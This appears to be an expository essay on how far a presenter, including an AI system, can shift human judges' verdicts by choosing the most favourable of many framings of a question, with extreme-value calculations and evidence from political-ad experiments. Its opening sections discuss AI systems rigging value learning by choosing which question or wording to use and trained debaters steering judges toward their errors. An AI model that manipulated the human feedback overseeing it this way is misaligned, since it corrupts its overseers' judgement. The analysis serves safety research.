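# How far a presenter can shift human verdicts by choosing the best of many presentations

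## What a presenter can choose and how a framing effect is measured

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how someone presents a question, while the facts and the options stay the same. Psychologists and economists usually study these effects one at a time. They write two versions of a question, give each to a different group of people, and compare the answers. Many of the differences they find are only a few percentage points.

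But that figure describes two versions that a researcher happened to write. Someone who can write a hundred versions and use the one that works best will get more than the typical effect. How much more can largely be calculated from the number of versions and how much their effects differ.

A *presentation* is one combination of wording, order and emphasis for a question whose options stay the same. The *presenter* is the person or AI system that chooses which presentation the judges see. The *verdict* is the judges' answer, measured as the share of a group who say yes or as the probability that a single judge says yes.

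### An AI that phrases its own questions

The problem matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody knows how to write human values down as a list of rules. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe a common alternative, which is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and have the AI do well by the standard of that model. Human verdicts are then the reference for everything the AI does. They expect some ways of asking to produce better answers than others, because each interacts differently with human biases. A careful survey designer could reduce this data-quality problem, but it gets worse if the AI writes the questions and one answer suits it better than the other.

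Stuart Armstrong's short post *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* describes an AI that is unsure whether humans value cake or death. A dull question gets the answer "cake", but the AI can also phrase a seductive question that gets the answer "death". If the AI assumes that humans are rational, it can explain both answers only with a complicated preference: humans value death in worlds where someone has asked them the seductive question, and cake in worlds where someone has asked the dull one. The AI can then ask whichever question leads to the goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong adds that treating the asking as a special kind of action does not help, because a spoken question is vibrations in the air, and a preference can depend on those as on anything else.

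He calls the example extreme, and real changes of wording do not turn a population from cake to death. But the problem has the same structure when the effects are small, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes that structure mathematically. In its main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Banking offers the easier rewards (10 units against 1). If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can pick its own goal by picking which parent to ask. In the paper's terms, a learning process is *riggable* when the goal that the agent can expect to learn depends on the agent's own actions. It is *uninfluenceable* when the answer depends only on facts outside the agent's control, as when both parents are sure to agree.

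Two wordings of one question are like the two parents. The presenter can rig the result by choosing between them if they get different verdicts and it knows which gets which, but the choice makes no difference if both always get the same verdict.

In the intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it gets "banker" half the time, so it cannot shift the expected result even though the parents will often disagree. Likewise, a presenter that cannot predict the effects of its wordings cannot exploit the variation in verdicts. This holds only if the child asks once. If it can ask both parents and keep the answer it prefers, a child who wants "banker" gets it three times in four, failing only when both say "doctor". An AI has the same advantage if it can try its wordings on a trial audience before it faces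 the real judges.

So evidence about how people judge on average can mislead. Irving and Askell make this point about debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters might suggest that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the problem in terms of distributions. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters may steer the argument so that most of the questions that reach a human fall inside that 1%, in which case the low ordinary error rate offers no protection. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar claim about safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation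 pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

These warnings concern whole arguments and whole questions. They are hard to quantify because nobody knows how many bad arguments there are or how persuasive the worst would be. A presenter that is only allowed to change how it presents a fixed question has less freedom, but researchers have measured many of the relevant effects, so we can try to calculate what the presenter gains.

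### Equivalent wordings and changes of emphasis

Some presentations are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Saying that 90 of 100 patients survive a treatment is equivalent to saying that 10 of 100 die. The famous example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, both described either in lives saved or in lives lost. Levin and colleagues call this risky choice framing, in a typology that *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) applies to software for recruiters. The typology also includes attribute framing, which describes a single property by its good or its bad side, as in the treatment example. Its third type, goal framing, stresses either what people gain by doing something or what they lose by not doing it.

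Other presentations emphasize different aspects of the same situation and do not strictly say the same thing. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, give the example of a clothing brand writing a slogan for a new line. Any slogan it considers makes only generic claims that hold for all the brand's products, yet one can bring durability to mind and another fashion. They also cite experiments in which people played the same cooperation game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

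When equivalent wordings produce different verdicts, a judge who sees both side by side has to admit that something went wrong, because no fact distinguishes them. An error is less clear when the versions differ in emphasis. The judge may reply that the second version reminded her of a consideration that matters, and that she was right to change her answer. The name of a game may even carry information, if it leads players to expect a certain kind of behaviour from each other.

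The kinds also differ in how many candidates they supply. There are far more ways to stress one feature of a policy over another than to restate a survival rate, and Dütting and colleagues describe the space of possible framings as vast. A presenter that searches widely will therefore probably search mostly among changes of emphasis, where it is also hardest to show that anybody has been misled.

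Both kinds count as presentation here. New evidence, false statements, fresh arguments and changes to the options do not. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes research on language models for tending to conflate framing with persuasion and with changes in the facts, and calculating the effect of presentation requires separating them. An unrestricted presenter could use all of these means at once, so presentation alone accounts for only part of what it could do to a verdict.

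### Preferences that people form when asked

For many questions, people may have no prior preference for a framing effect to distort. Psychologists call preferences *constructed* when people form them while answering, from whatever reasons and values come to mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that because people build preferences from reasons and values, preferences are not the basic thing an AI should aim at. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran) adds that people also form preferences over time by interacting with adaptive technology, including the systems that are supposed to be learning what they prefer.

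In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong recalls a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists could report freely from the United States when that question came first, and 73% agreed when it followed a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Some respondents presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security, but Armstrong guesses that most had mild versions of both, and that the opening question made one of them more prominent in their minds. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the true one.

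Irving and Askell lean toward the opposite view, that a right answer often exists even when a person cannot give it. They consider defining that answer as what the person would say if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and a warning about each of her biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. If Irving and Askell are right, a framing effect moves the verdict closer to the right answer or further from it, whereas if Armstrong is right, it moves the verdict from one acceptable answer to another, and whoever picks the presentation determines which.

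The calculation does not require choosing between them, but the disagreement affects where to set the zero point. Without an agreed true verdict, one cannot measure effects as distances from it. The practical substitute is the average verdict over all the candidate presentations. This is a convention, and the average presentation may not be fair, since if most of the candidates lean towards yes, the average does too.

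The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon* reports two general results from decades of surveys in which economists asked people to put a value on things such as wildlife lost in an oil spill. Stated preferences respond to superficial changes in the question, and they respond less than they should to changes of substance. The second result makes the first more serious, because if a real difference between two policies barely moves the judges, a 3-point shift from wording may outweigh it.

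### The model and the 3-point frame

Take one question, one population of judges and N candidate presentations, numbered by i. Let M be the average verdict over the whole pool of presentations from which the candidates come. The verdict under presentation i is then

V(i) = M + X(i),

where X(i) is the shift that presentation i produces, in percentage points. The shifts average zero over the pool by construction. Their standard deviation is the *spread*, written σ. A presenter that aims at yes looks for the largest X(i), and one that aims at no looks for the smallest.

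Suppose the pool contains five presentations, with verdicts of 46, 49, 50, 51 and 54% yes. The average is 50%, the shifts are −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4, and σ is the square root of 34/5, or about 2.6 points. Choosing the presentation most favourable to yes gains 4 points over the average. The *reachable range*, from the lowest yes percentage to the highest, is 8 points.

The spread differs from the average effect of a message, which many persuasion experiments measure by comparing people who saw a message with people who saw none. Whatever the average effect, a presenter gains from choosing among messages only if their effects vary. If every message in a campaign raises support by exactly 5 points, the average effect is 5 and the spread is zero, so it makes no difference which message the campaign picks. If half of the messages raise support by 5 points and half lower it by 5, the average effect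 is zero, and a summary might well report that the messages do not work. But the spread is 5, and a presenter that can tell the two halves apart gains 5 points over a random choice. A question to judges has no natural "no message" condition, since the presenter has to present the question in some way.

The later calculations use an example called the *3-point frame*, which is one feature of a question that has exactly two versions, with verdicts 3 points apart. If 51.5% of people answer yes to one version and 48.5% to the other, the average is 50% and each version lies 1.5 points from it, so σ is 1.5. It is easy to use 3 by mistake, because experiments report the difference between versions while the formulas use the distance from the mean. The gain from selection is proportional to σ, so this mistake would double every result.

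The halving works because the two versions are the whole pool. If a researcher had drawn two wordings at random from a large pool with normally distributed effects, the expected gap between them would be about 1.13σ. A typical gap of 3 points would then suggest a σ of about 2.7, and a single observed gap would give only a very rough estimate of σ.

Detecting even the 3-point difference takes a large sample. People remember what they have just answered, so researchers normally assign each person at random to one version and compare groups. When the shares are near 50% and each group has n members, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). For a true difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error, each version needs about 2,200 people. With 200 people per version, the standard error is 5 points, so two identical wordings could easily appear to differ by more than 3 points. X(i)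 and σ refer to the true effects, without this noise. The measured difference is also a net figure. A difference of 3 points might mean that 3% of people answer yes only under the first version, or that 10% do so while another 7% answer yes only under the second.

Given σ and N, one can calculate the likely size of the best shift among the candidates. The presenter still has to find the candidate that produces it, and how much of that shift it can get depends on how well it predicts the effects or how many people it can test them on. Even the best candidate may not change the decision. If a simple majority decides and the average verdict is 49%, the better version of the 3-point frame brings the verdict to 50.5% and the proposal passes. If the average verdict is 40%, the same choice brings it to 41.5% and the proposal still fails.

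## The expected best of N presentations

Suppose a presenter draws N candidates at random from the pool, knows the exact effect of each, and uses the most favourable. B is the largest of the N shifts, in percentage points. It varies with the candidates drawn, and its expected value, E[B], is the presenter's average gain over someone who picks a presentation at random.

The expected gain is zero with one candidate, because the shifts average zero over the pool. With more candidates, it depends on N, the spread σ, and the shape of the distribution of shifts. Most of the theory concerns the normal distribution. That is a natural first guess if each shift is the sum of many small influences, but it is only a guess, and the expected gain depends heavily on it when N is very large.

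### A ceiling on the gain

If the effects are normal, the expected gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, calls this the MGF bound, after the moment generating function that the proof uses. The moment generating function of a random quantity X is E[exp(sX)], the average of the exponential of s times X, for a number s that one is free to choose. For a normal X with mean zero and standard deviation σ it equals exp(s²σ²/2). Take any positive s. Then:

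1. exp(s·E[B]) ≤ E[exp(s·B)]. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. This is Jensen's inequality.
2. E[exp(s·B)] = E[max exp(s·X(i))]. The exponential always increases, so the candidate with the largest shift also has the largest exponential.
3. E[max exp(s·X(i))] ≤ the sum of E[exp(s·X(i))] over all N candidates. The largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum.
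4. That sum is N·exp(s²σ²/2), because each of the N terms is the moment generating function of a normal effect.
5. Taking logarithms of the first and last expressions and dividing by s gives E[B] ≤ (ln N)/s + sσ²/2.

Since this holds for every positive s, one can pick the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. The first term falls as s grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at s = √(2 ln N)/σ, and each term is then half of σ√(2 ln N). So

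E[B] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

None of the five steps assumes that the effects are independent. Step 3 holds for any positive numbers, so a presenter cannot exceed the ceiling by assembling candidates whose effects are positively or negatively correlated.

The effects need not be exactly normal either. Nobel gives a general version that works with any upper limit on the moment generating function. For instance, the 3-point frame satisfies the normal limit, although it shifts verdicts only by +1.5 or −1.5. The ceiling for two candidates is 1.18 × 1.5, or about 1.8 points, and a presenter that has both versions gains 1.5.

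### How close independent candidates come

The ceiling is useful for independent normal draws because the real gain is not very far below it, and counting candidates shows why. The expected number of candidates whose shift exceeds some level is N times the chance that a single candidate exceeds it. For a standard normal draw, the chance of exceeding a high level x is slightly less than φ(x)/x, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. At the ceiling, x = √(2 ln N) and φ(x) = 1/(N√(2π)). The N cancels, so the expected number of candidates above the ceiling is a little under 1/√(4π ln N). With a thousand candidates that is about 0.1, so the best one usually falls short of the ceiling.

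At a level one tenth lower, 0.9√(2 ln N), the expected number of candidates above the level is about 0.4 when N is a thousand, 1.1 when N is a million and 3.4 when N is a billion. This number grows without limit as N increases, as it does for any fixed fraction below 1 in place of 0.9. So the ratio of the true gain to the ceiling tends to 1, but very slowly.

The next term in the approximation accounts for most of the shortfall. Write e(N) for the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, so that perfect selection gains σ times e(N). DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, derive an expansion that begins

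e(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N)),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For a thousand candidates the correction lowers the estimate from 3.72 to 3.27, and the exact value is 3.24. They argue that people should stop using √(2 ln N) as an estimate of the mean unless N is "fantastically large". Their preferred substitute is the level that a single normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N (the 0.56 is exp(−γ)), which gives 3.86 at ten thousand where the exact value is 3.85.

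For exact values one needs an integral:

e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. The maximum equals x when one of the N draws lands at x and the other N − 1 all land below it. For N = 2 the integral works out to 1/√π. Beyond very small N it has no simple formula, so people compute it numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for every N up to 200. For larger N, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fit short formulas that hold up to a hundred million draws. They also fit the standard deviation of the maximum, which appears in the last column below.

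The columns in points assume a large pool of independent normal effects with σ = 1.5, the same spread as the 3-point frame.

| Candidates N | Exact e(N) | Ceiling √(2 ln N) | Expected gain (points) | Standard deviation of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.9 | 0.53 |
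| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 7.3 | 0.37 |

The value in the first row is lower than the 1.5 points for the 3-point frame because two independent draws often fall on the same side of the average, while the frame's two versions always fall on opposite sides.

With a spread of 1.5 points, a presenter that searches a thousand presentations gains about 5 points. A second presenter aiming for the answer "no" can gain as much in the other direction. The reachable range is therefore twice the gain on average, about 10 points for a thousand candidates and 15 for a million. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) computes this range directly and gets 5.015σ for a hundred draws, twice the 2.51 in the table.

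Each additional candidate adds less to the expected gain than the one before. Going from one candidate to ten adds 2.3 points, more than going from a hundred to ten thousand (2.0 points). To double the gain from a hundred candidates, a presenter would need about two million. With ten billion candidates, e(N) is only 6.45, so the gain would still be just under 10 points.

Increasing the spread of the pool, σ, helps much more than adding candidates. Ten candidates from a pool with σ = 3 gain 4.6 points on average, nearly as much as a thousand from a pool with σ = 1.5. In *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation*, Paes Leme, Stein and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of dividing a fixed total variance among many normal variables to get the largest expected maximum. They prove that variables with tiny variances add very little even collectively, so a near-optimal division can ignore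 most of them. A presenter has no fixed variance to divide, but it too should prefer a few large departures from the usual wording to many small ones. The size of σ for real questions therefore matters most, and we can learn it only from experiments.

### How much one search differs from another

E[B] is an average over many possible searches. A single search could do better or worse, but luck affects the result surprisingly little, even though B is a maximum.

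If the draws are independent, the best of N falls below a level x with probability Φ(x/σ)^N, because all N candidates must fall below x. With a thousand candidates and σ = 1.5, the chance that the best one gains less than 3.75 points is about 1 in 500, and the chance that it gains more than 6.75 is about 1 in 300. Two presenters that each searched separately through a thousand candidates would nearly always end up within a couple of points of each other.

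The spread between searches also shrinks as N grows. Nobel gives the limiting law. Subtract from the best standard normal draw the centring value

b(N) = √(2 ln N) − ln(4π ln N) / (2√(2 ln N)),

multiply the difference by √(2 ln N), and the probability that the result is below x approaches exp(−exp(−x)). Statisticians call this the Gumbel distribution. Its mean is γ, which is where the γ in the correction term came from. Its standard deviation is about 1.28, so the standard deviation of the best draw is roughly 1.28/√(2 ln N). For a million candidates that is 0.24, close to the 0.25 that Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula gives. The Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side, so a lucky search can beat the average by more than an unlucky one is likely to miss it.

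If the effects are independent and the presenter can identify the best presentation, a large search produces nearly the full expected gain almost every time. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit presenters, because the gain does not depend on a lucky find.

### Near-duplicates

Real candidates are not independent draws. If a presenter asks a language model for a thousand rewordings of one draft, many will differ only by a synonym or a comma, and most will affect the verdict in much the same way as the draft.

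The simplest model gives every pair of candidates the same correlation r. One can then split each effect into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own, as *The graph alignment problem* (2024) does in a proof about correlated maxima:

X(i) = σ√r·Z(0) + σ√(1−r)·Z(i),

where Z(0), Z(1) and so on are independent standard normal draws. The shared part is the same whichever candidate the presenter picks, so it drops out of the choice. It averages zero, and what remains is

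E[B] = σ√(1−r)·e(N).

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) derives all the moments of such ranked values from those of the independent case. With r = 0.5 the factor is 0.71, so a thousand candidates gain 3.4 points instead of the 4.9 they would gain if they were independent. Fifty-six independent candidates would also gain 3.4 points. With r = 0.9 the gain from a thousand candidates falls to 1.5 points.

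A researcher can easily apply this factor twice by mistake. Suppose σ is 1.5 points over all the ways of putting the question, and r is 0.5 among the rewordings of one draft. If she tests some of those rewordings against each other, she will measure a spread of 1.5 × 0.71, or about 1.06 points, because the part they share does not add to the spread. Multiplying 1.06 by e(1,000) gives the right answer, 3.4 points. Multiplying again by √(1−r) to allow for correlation would give 2.4, which is too low. The factor is needed only when σ comes from a wider pool than the candidates do.

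The shared part does make the result less predictable. In the same example, the standard deviation of the gain rises from 0.5 points to 1.1, nearly all of it due to the draft. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) proves a general bound: the variance of the maximum is at most a constant times σ²/ln N plus a constant times the largest covariance between candidates. Increasing N can shrink the first term but not the second.

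A sensible presenter would start from several drafts, which can recover most of the gain lost to near-duplicates. Suppose it writes ten drafts and rewords each a hundred times, with r = 0.5 between rewordings of the same draft and no correlation between drafts. If it picks the draft with the best shared part and then the best rewording of that draft, it gains 0.71σ × (1.54 + 2.51), or 4.3 points. Picking the best of all thousand directly must do at least as well, so the gain is between 4.3 points and the 4.9 that full independence would give.

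The claim that 4.9 is an upper limit here rests on a comparison inequality, which gives conditions under which one collection of normal variables must have at least as large an expected maximum as another, without computing either. *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* (Chatterjee, 2008) gives a short proof of the best-known one. Suppose that, for every pair of candidates, the average squared difference between their effects is at least as large in one collection of N candidates as in a second. Then the first collection has at least as large an expected maximum. The proof gradually blends the second collection into the first and shows that the expected value of a smoothed version of the maximum never decreases along the way. The result is intuitive because a presenter gains more from choosing among candidates whose effects differ more.

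If all the candidates have the same variance, they are closer together exactly when their correlations are higher. In that case, an older theorem by Slepian gives a stronger conclusion than the first theorem. It shows that higher correlations lower the chance that the best candidate exceeds any given level, and so lower the best candidate's average as well. Duchemin's *Slepian and Gordon Theorems with application* presents both theorems.

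Negative correlations between the candidates' effects help the presenter, but the benefit is tiny when there are many candidates. With two candidates, if one wording's effect is always the exact opposite of the other's, the expected gain is 0.80σ instead of 0.56σ. Many candidates cannot all oppose each other. The lowest correlation that N variables can share is −1/(N−1), and at that value the factor √(1−r) equals √(N/(N−1)), which is 1.41 for two candidates and 1.0005 for a thousand. *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (Mulgund, 2026) proves that no uneven pattern of correlations does better, which settles an old conjecture in communication theory. One corollary is that the largest expected maximum N jointly normal variables with unit variance can have is √(N/(N−1)) times e(N). The comparison inequalities cannot establish this limit, because an arbitrary pattern may put some pairs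 closer together and others further apart than equal correlations do.

Even without joint normality, dependence between the effects can raise the expected best only slightly. DasGupta and colleagues use an inequality by Lai and Robbins, which is based on the fact that the best candidate cannot exceed a chosen level by more than the sum of the amounts by which all the candidates exceed it. If each effect is normal on its own, the expected best of a thousand is at most 3.37σ under any dependence, compared with 3.24σ under independence.

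A guaranteed minimum is harder to obtain. Hartigan (2014), in *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables*, shows that the maximum is at least about λ√(2 ln N), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With a common correlation r, λ is 1−r, so at r = 0.5 the guarantee is 0.5√(2 ln N), while the true value is about 0.71√(2 ln N). If two of the thousand candidates are exact copies, λ is zero and so is the guarantee, although the duplicate hardly lowers the expected best.

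### Effects that are not normal

In a large search, the expected best depends only on the distribution's upper tail. Everything so far assumes a bell curve, whose upper tail falls off extremely fast, but other distributions with the same σ have different tails.

Suppose first that the effects are uniform, meaning equally likely to take any value between two limits. If their standard deviation is σ, the upper limit is √3σ, or about 1.73σ, above the mean. No presentation can exceed that limit, and the expected best of N is 1.73σ × (N−1)/(N+1) above the mean. With 100 candidates, the expected best is already within 2% of the limit, so increasing N to a million adds very little. Nobel notes that, in general, the best of many independent draws from a bounded distribution converges to the upper end.

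If effects are exponentially distributed, the tail shrinks by the same factor with every additional point, whereas a normal tail shrinks faster the further out one goes. The expected best of N exponential effects is σ(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N), or roughly σ(ln N − 0.42). Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3σ, however large N already is. *Non-asymptotic variance bounds and deviation inequalities by optimal transport* (2017) covers a family of distributions that includes both shapes. When the tail falls like exp(−x^α), the maximum for large N is close to (ln N)^(1/α), which is the square root of ln N for normal-type tails (α = 2) and ln N for exponential ones (α = 1).

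With a power-law tail, the growth is faster still. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, making the search a thousand times larger makes the best effect about ten times larger. The table shows the expected gains, in units of σ, for the four shapes, all with mean zero and the same standard deviation.

| Candidates N | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law (1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
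| 100 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

With ten candidates the shape hardly matters. With a million, the largest entry is about ninety times the smallest.

If only σ is known, the expected gain is at most σ√N, because the largest of N squared effects cannot exceed their sum. For a thousand candidates this bound is about 32σ, or 47 points when σ is 1.5, which is too loose to be useful in practice. Correa and Romero (2021) prove a sharper result for independent draws from one fixed distribution in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum*. If the average of |X|^p is finite, where X is a single draw, the expected maximum grows more slowly than N^(1/p). A finite σ is the case p = 2, so the growth must eventually be slower than √N. If only the mean is finite, the growth can be arbitrarily close to proportional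 to N.

Some of these numbers are impossible as framing effects. At σ = 1.5, the power law gives a shift of 232 points from a million candidates, but a verdict can move by at most 100, so no power law can hold for arbitrarily large shifts. However, this limit is too high to justify the normal curve. An exponential tail with σ = 1.5 gives 20 points at a million candidates, which is possible for a question near 50%.

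Ordinary-looking distributions can also have heavy tails. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates the best of 10,000 draws from a lognormal distribution, which arises when many small influences multiply instead of adding. The best draw averages about 50, which is 22 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for a normal distribution. How much a presenter gains by choosing the best presentation therefore depends heavily on whether the effects of its features add or multiply.

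### Evidence from tens of messages

Suppose a researcher tries to resolve this by testing 50 presentations, and finds a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a spread of 1.5 points. Can she use the normal row for a million candidates?

Two different pools would probably have given her the same result. In one, the effects follow the normal curve up to 5 points and then stop, because no wording can move this population further. She can't expect to notice that the curve stops, because even if it continued, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of her 50 presentations exceeded 5 points. The best of a million presentations from this pool gains 5 points.

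In the other pool, one presentation in 10,000 happens to touch on something people care about deeply and shifts the verdict by 15 points. The rest are normal. These rare presentations raise σ only from 1.50 to 1.51, and the chance that her sample includes one is 0.5%. But a million candidates would contain about a hundred of them, so the presenter would gain at least 15 points. The normal calculation gives 7.3, which could therefore be off by half in either direction, and her data don't rule out either error.

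Measurement noise makes this worse. With 200 people per presentation, the standard error of a single share near 50% is 3.5 points, more than twice the spread she is trying to study. The noise is close to normal, so a histogram of measured effects will look like a bell curve almost regardless of how the true effects are distributed.

The central limit theorem does not do much to justify assuming a bell curve either. Under the theorem, a sum of many small independent influences is approximately normal, but the approximation is good near the mean and can fail badly far from it. If scores were normal, the best of a million presentations would be expected to sit nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A sum of ten equal two-version features, for example, looks fairly normal near its centre but cannot be more than 3.2 standard deviations above its mean.

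To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the rare 15-point presentations, the researcher would have to test about 30,000 of them. At a hundred people each, that is three million participants. The e(N) table is therefore reasonably reliable for searches about as large as the samples researchers have tested, but it depends more and more on assumption for larger searches. A presenter that tests its candidates on people needs just as many participants, so it can search a million presentations only if it has some easier, less accurate way to predict their effects.

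## How much verdicts vary from one presentation to another

Choosing the best of a thousand presentations gains about 1 point if the spread σ is 0.3, 5 points if it is 1.5 and 32 points if it is 10. Each of these spreads is realistic for some kind of question.

Researchers rarely measure σ directly, because they would have to test many presentations of the same question on large groups of people, and most framing experiments compare only two. Some of the best evidence comes from political persuasion, where campaigns and academics have tested hundreds of messages. These messages differ in more than presentation, since one may contain a fact or argument that another leaves out, but the tests show how much results can vary across a large pool of messages.

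### Separating true spread from sampling error

Suppose a researcher tests 100 wordings of a question on 400 people each, and the yes shares are all near 50%. Sampling error alone gives each share a standard error of 2.5 points. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the measured shares will have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2.5²), or about 2.9 points, because the variances of independent quantities add. Using 2.9 as σ would give an expected gain of 9.4 points from the best of a thousand wordings, instead of the correct 4.9.

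Random-effects meta-analysis reverses this addition. It treats each measured effect as a sum of three parts:

Y(i) = μ + X(i) + ε(i),

where μ is the average effect, X(i) is the true shift from that average, as before, and ε(i) is sampling error. The variance of the measured effects is then σ² plus the average error variance. The researcher can calculate the total from the results and the error variance from the group sizes, and the difference is an estimate of σ². In the example, 8.5 − 6.25 = 2.25, and the square root is 1.5. (Meta-analysts usually write τ for this quantity.) Real analyses also give more weight to the more precise estimates and allow for errors that several estimates share. If ten messages have the same comparison group, and that group happens to be unusually hostile, all ten messages will look better than they are.

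The subtraction gives an imprecise estimate of σ when most of the variance is error. The variance of 100 measured shares is uncertain by about 14%, which is 1.2 in this example, so the estimate of σ could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 2.2. With 40,000 participants, the researcher could usually show that the wordings differ, but she would not know whether σ is closer to 1 or to 2.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. They estimated an average effect on vote choice of 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but could not reject the hypothesis that every advertisement had the same effect (P = 0.07). A presenter would gain from choosing among the advertisements if the standard deviation were 2 points, but not if it were zero.

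### An archive of 617 advertisements

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) gives tighter estimates from a much larger collection of experiments. It analyses 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 participants. Swayable gave the researchers every experiment that met their criteria, so neither the campaigns nor any journal could hold back disappointing results.

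Each experiment randomly assigned online participants to watch one of a campaign's advertisements or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 100, so an effect of 2 points means the average stated likelihood rose by 2 percentage points. The results were similar when the researchers converted each answer into a vote for one side or the other. A typical advertisement had between 350 and 700 viewers, which is far too few to measure that advertisement's effect well but enough to estimate how much effects varied across all the advertisements.

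| Elections | Average effect (points) | True spread σ (points) | 95% interval for σ | σ within one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread in the text of the article from 1.5 to 1.4, the figure in the article's results table.

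The last column matters most for a presenter, because the main estimate of σ includes differences between races, which a presenter with one question cannot exploit. Hewitt and colleagues removed these differences by comparing advertisements only with others in the same experiment. The spread fell only slightly, so most of it comes from the advertisements. At the 2018 value of 1.3 points, the best of ten advertisements would beat the average one by about 2 points, and the best of a thousand by about 4. At the 2020 presidential value, the best of a thousand would beat the average one by only 1 point.

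Voters' unfamiliarity with the candidates probably explains part of the larger spread in 2018, though the archive does not establish this. People knew Donald Trump and Joe Biden very well by late 2020, and they knew much less about candidates for Congress. But the lower-level races of 2020 also had less familiar candidates, and their spread was only 0.5. The 2018 experiments included some primaries, in which voters cannot simply go by party, but the surveys also differed in other ways between the two years.

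The spread was also larger for opinions than for intended votes. Someone can like a candidate a little more without becoming more likely to vote for her. When Swayable asked how favourably people felt towards a candidate, the estimates of σ were 1.7, 0.85 and 0.4 points for the three groups of elections.

An estimate of σ from the archive could be too high or too low for pure presentation. Advertisements for one candidate can differ in their facts, images and music, none of which a presenter can vary if they may not change the content of a question. But the archive also leaves out the weaker and stranger ideas that professionals chose not to produce, and an AI that generates wordings freely might produce a more varied pool.

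Hewitt and colleagues also mention two large collections from outside politics. Milkman and colleagues tested 22 messages promoting flu vaccination and found effects of 1 to 3 points. The gap between the best and worst of 22 normal draws averages 3.8σ, so the 2-point gap here suggests a σ of about 0.5 points, or less if part of the gap is noise. Berman and Van den Bulte examined 4,964 experiments on website design. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and the effects had a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units, which would be about 2 points on a question that divides people evenly.

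### Whether judges are more like survey participants or voters

Advertisements have far smaller effects in real campaigns than in surveys. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the difference using earlier research, which estimated that gaining one vote through television advertising costs about $200. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an average survey effect of 1.51 points corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field, a factor of about 100. If the same factor applied to a presenter's judges, a σ of 1.4 would become 0.014, and the best of a thousand presentations would gain less than a twentieth of a point, too little to worry about.

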